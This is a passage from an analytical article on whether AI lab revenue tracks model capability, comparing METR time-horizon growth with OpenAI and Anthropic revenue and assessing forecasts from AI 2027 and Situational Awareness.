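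The starting figure was low, since OpenAI alone was earning that much, but starting from $30 billion would bring the date forward by only three or four months. The growth rate matters much more. If revenue tripled each year, the date would be nearly two years later.

The forecasters give some weight to extrapolating revenue but prefer to forecast capability directly, because revenue trends change all the time and they want to predict what drives the changes. They also don't know what level of revenue would show that AI had matched human abilities. Every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off, though they think AI could be an exception because in principle it can do everything.

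Their own model predicts when AI will be able to replace a lab's entire coding staff, a milestone they call the Automated Coder. It starts from the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation group METR of how long a task, timed by how long it would take a skilled person, a model can complete about half the time. They extend the trend in time horizons and guess what length would mean coding is fully automated. They then allow for a possible slowdown in computing power and other inputs, for AI speeding up its own development, and for the chance that longer tasks become progressively easier to master.

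Anthropic's growth in 2026 showed that the AI 2027 team's first reason for distrusting revenue trends was a good one. But the team's capability forecasts have been unstable too. The model behind AI 2027 predicted superhuman coders in 2027 or 2028, but its December 2025 version predicted them in 2032. The team attributes most of that change to better modeling and only a small part to new evidence. Within a year of this revision, Anthropic's revenue passed AI 2027's figures.

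Automating coding could also raise a lab's capability long before it raises revenue. Dean expects the leading lab to delay releasing its best models in 2027 and use them for its own research. He forecasts that the share of its computing power that serves customers will fall from 33 percent in 2024 to 13 percent in late 2027, but that revenue will still grow because total computing power will grow so quickly. If he is right about how labs will behave, revenue will become a worse measure of capability when capability starts to rise fastest.

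### How closely revenue has followed capability

Time horizons and revenue have both grown exponentially, so plotting one against the other would show a strong correlation even if they were unrelated. A more useful test is whether someone who knew how capable models would become could have predicted revenue better than someone who just extended the revenue trend.

According to AI 2027, METR found that time horizons had doubled every four months since 2024, or eightfold growth a year. The two labs' combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.6-fold in 2025. If capability grew at the same rate in both years, knowing that rate would not have improved a revenue forecast. Forecasters who assumed the same link between capability and revenue as in 2024 would have predicted $20 billion for the start of 2026, the same figure they would have got by extending the revenue trend.

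METR's results for individual models give a different answer. The time horizon was about 9 minutes for a late-2023 version of GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. By this measure, capability grew about 4.4-fold in the first year and 7-fold in the second. If revenue depends on a fixed power of the time horizon, the first year's figures imply that:

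revenue growth = (time horizon growth)^0.76

That formula predicts about $29 billion for the start of 2026, close to the actual $30 billion. So capability explains the acceleration of revenue in 2025 almost perfectly under some measurements and not at all under others, and we can't tell which result is right from two years of data.

The timing of the two large jumps in revenue suggests that they had different causes. OpenAI's run rate went from $210 million at the start of 2023 to $1 billion that August, after it began selling ChatGPT subscriptions. It had been selling similar models to developers for some time, so the new product probably mattered more than any new ability. Anthropic's jump in early 2026 looks more like the result of a model crossing a capability threshold. Claude Code had been on sale for most of a year when Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and Anthropic's run rate then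 rose from $9 billion at the end of December to more than $19 billion by about March.

Coding customers evidently respond to a better model within months, which supports the idea that steady improvement can produce sudden revenue once models become reliable enough for a particular job. This doesn't show how reliable a model has to be for law or accounting, or how quickly those customers would respond. OpenAI's revenue was flat after GPT-6.2, so a new model doesn't always bring in more money.

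All these comparisons depend heavily on Anthropic's surge in the first half of 2026, which decided most of the ratios in the eleven-row table. If coding agents had taken off a year later and Anthropic had stayed on its early trend, its run rate in September would have been $24 billion. OpenAI would have been the leading lab, and Aschenbrenner's forecast would have been more than three times too high. The trend line for the two labs together would have been slightly too high instead of 30 percent too low, and Anthropic's plan for 2027 would look about right.

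Selection bias further weakens this record. Nobody collected a full set of revenue forecasts in 2024 and waited to see which did best. *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027 are easy to find partly because AI has since grown so fast. Equally confident forecasts that failed may have been forgotten, and so may sceptics' numerical forecasts that were roughly right.
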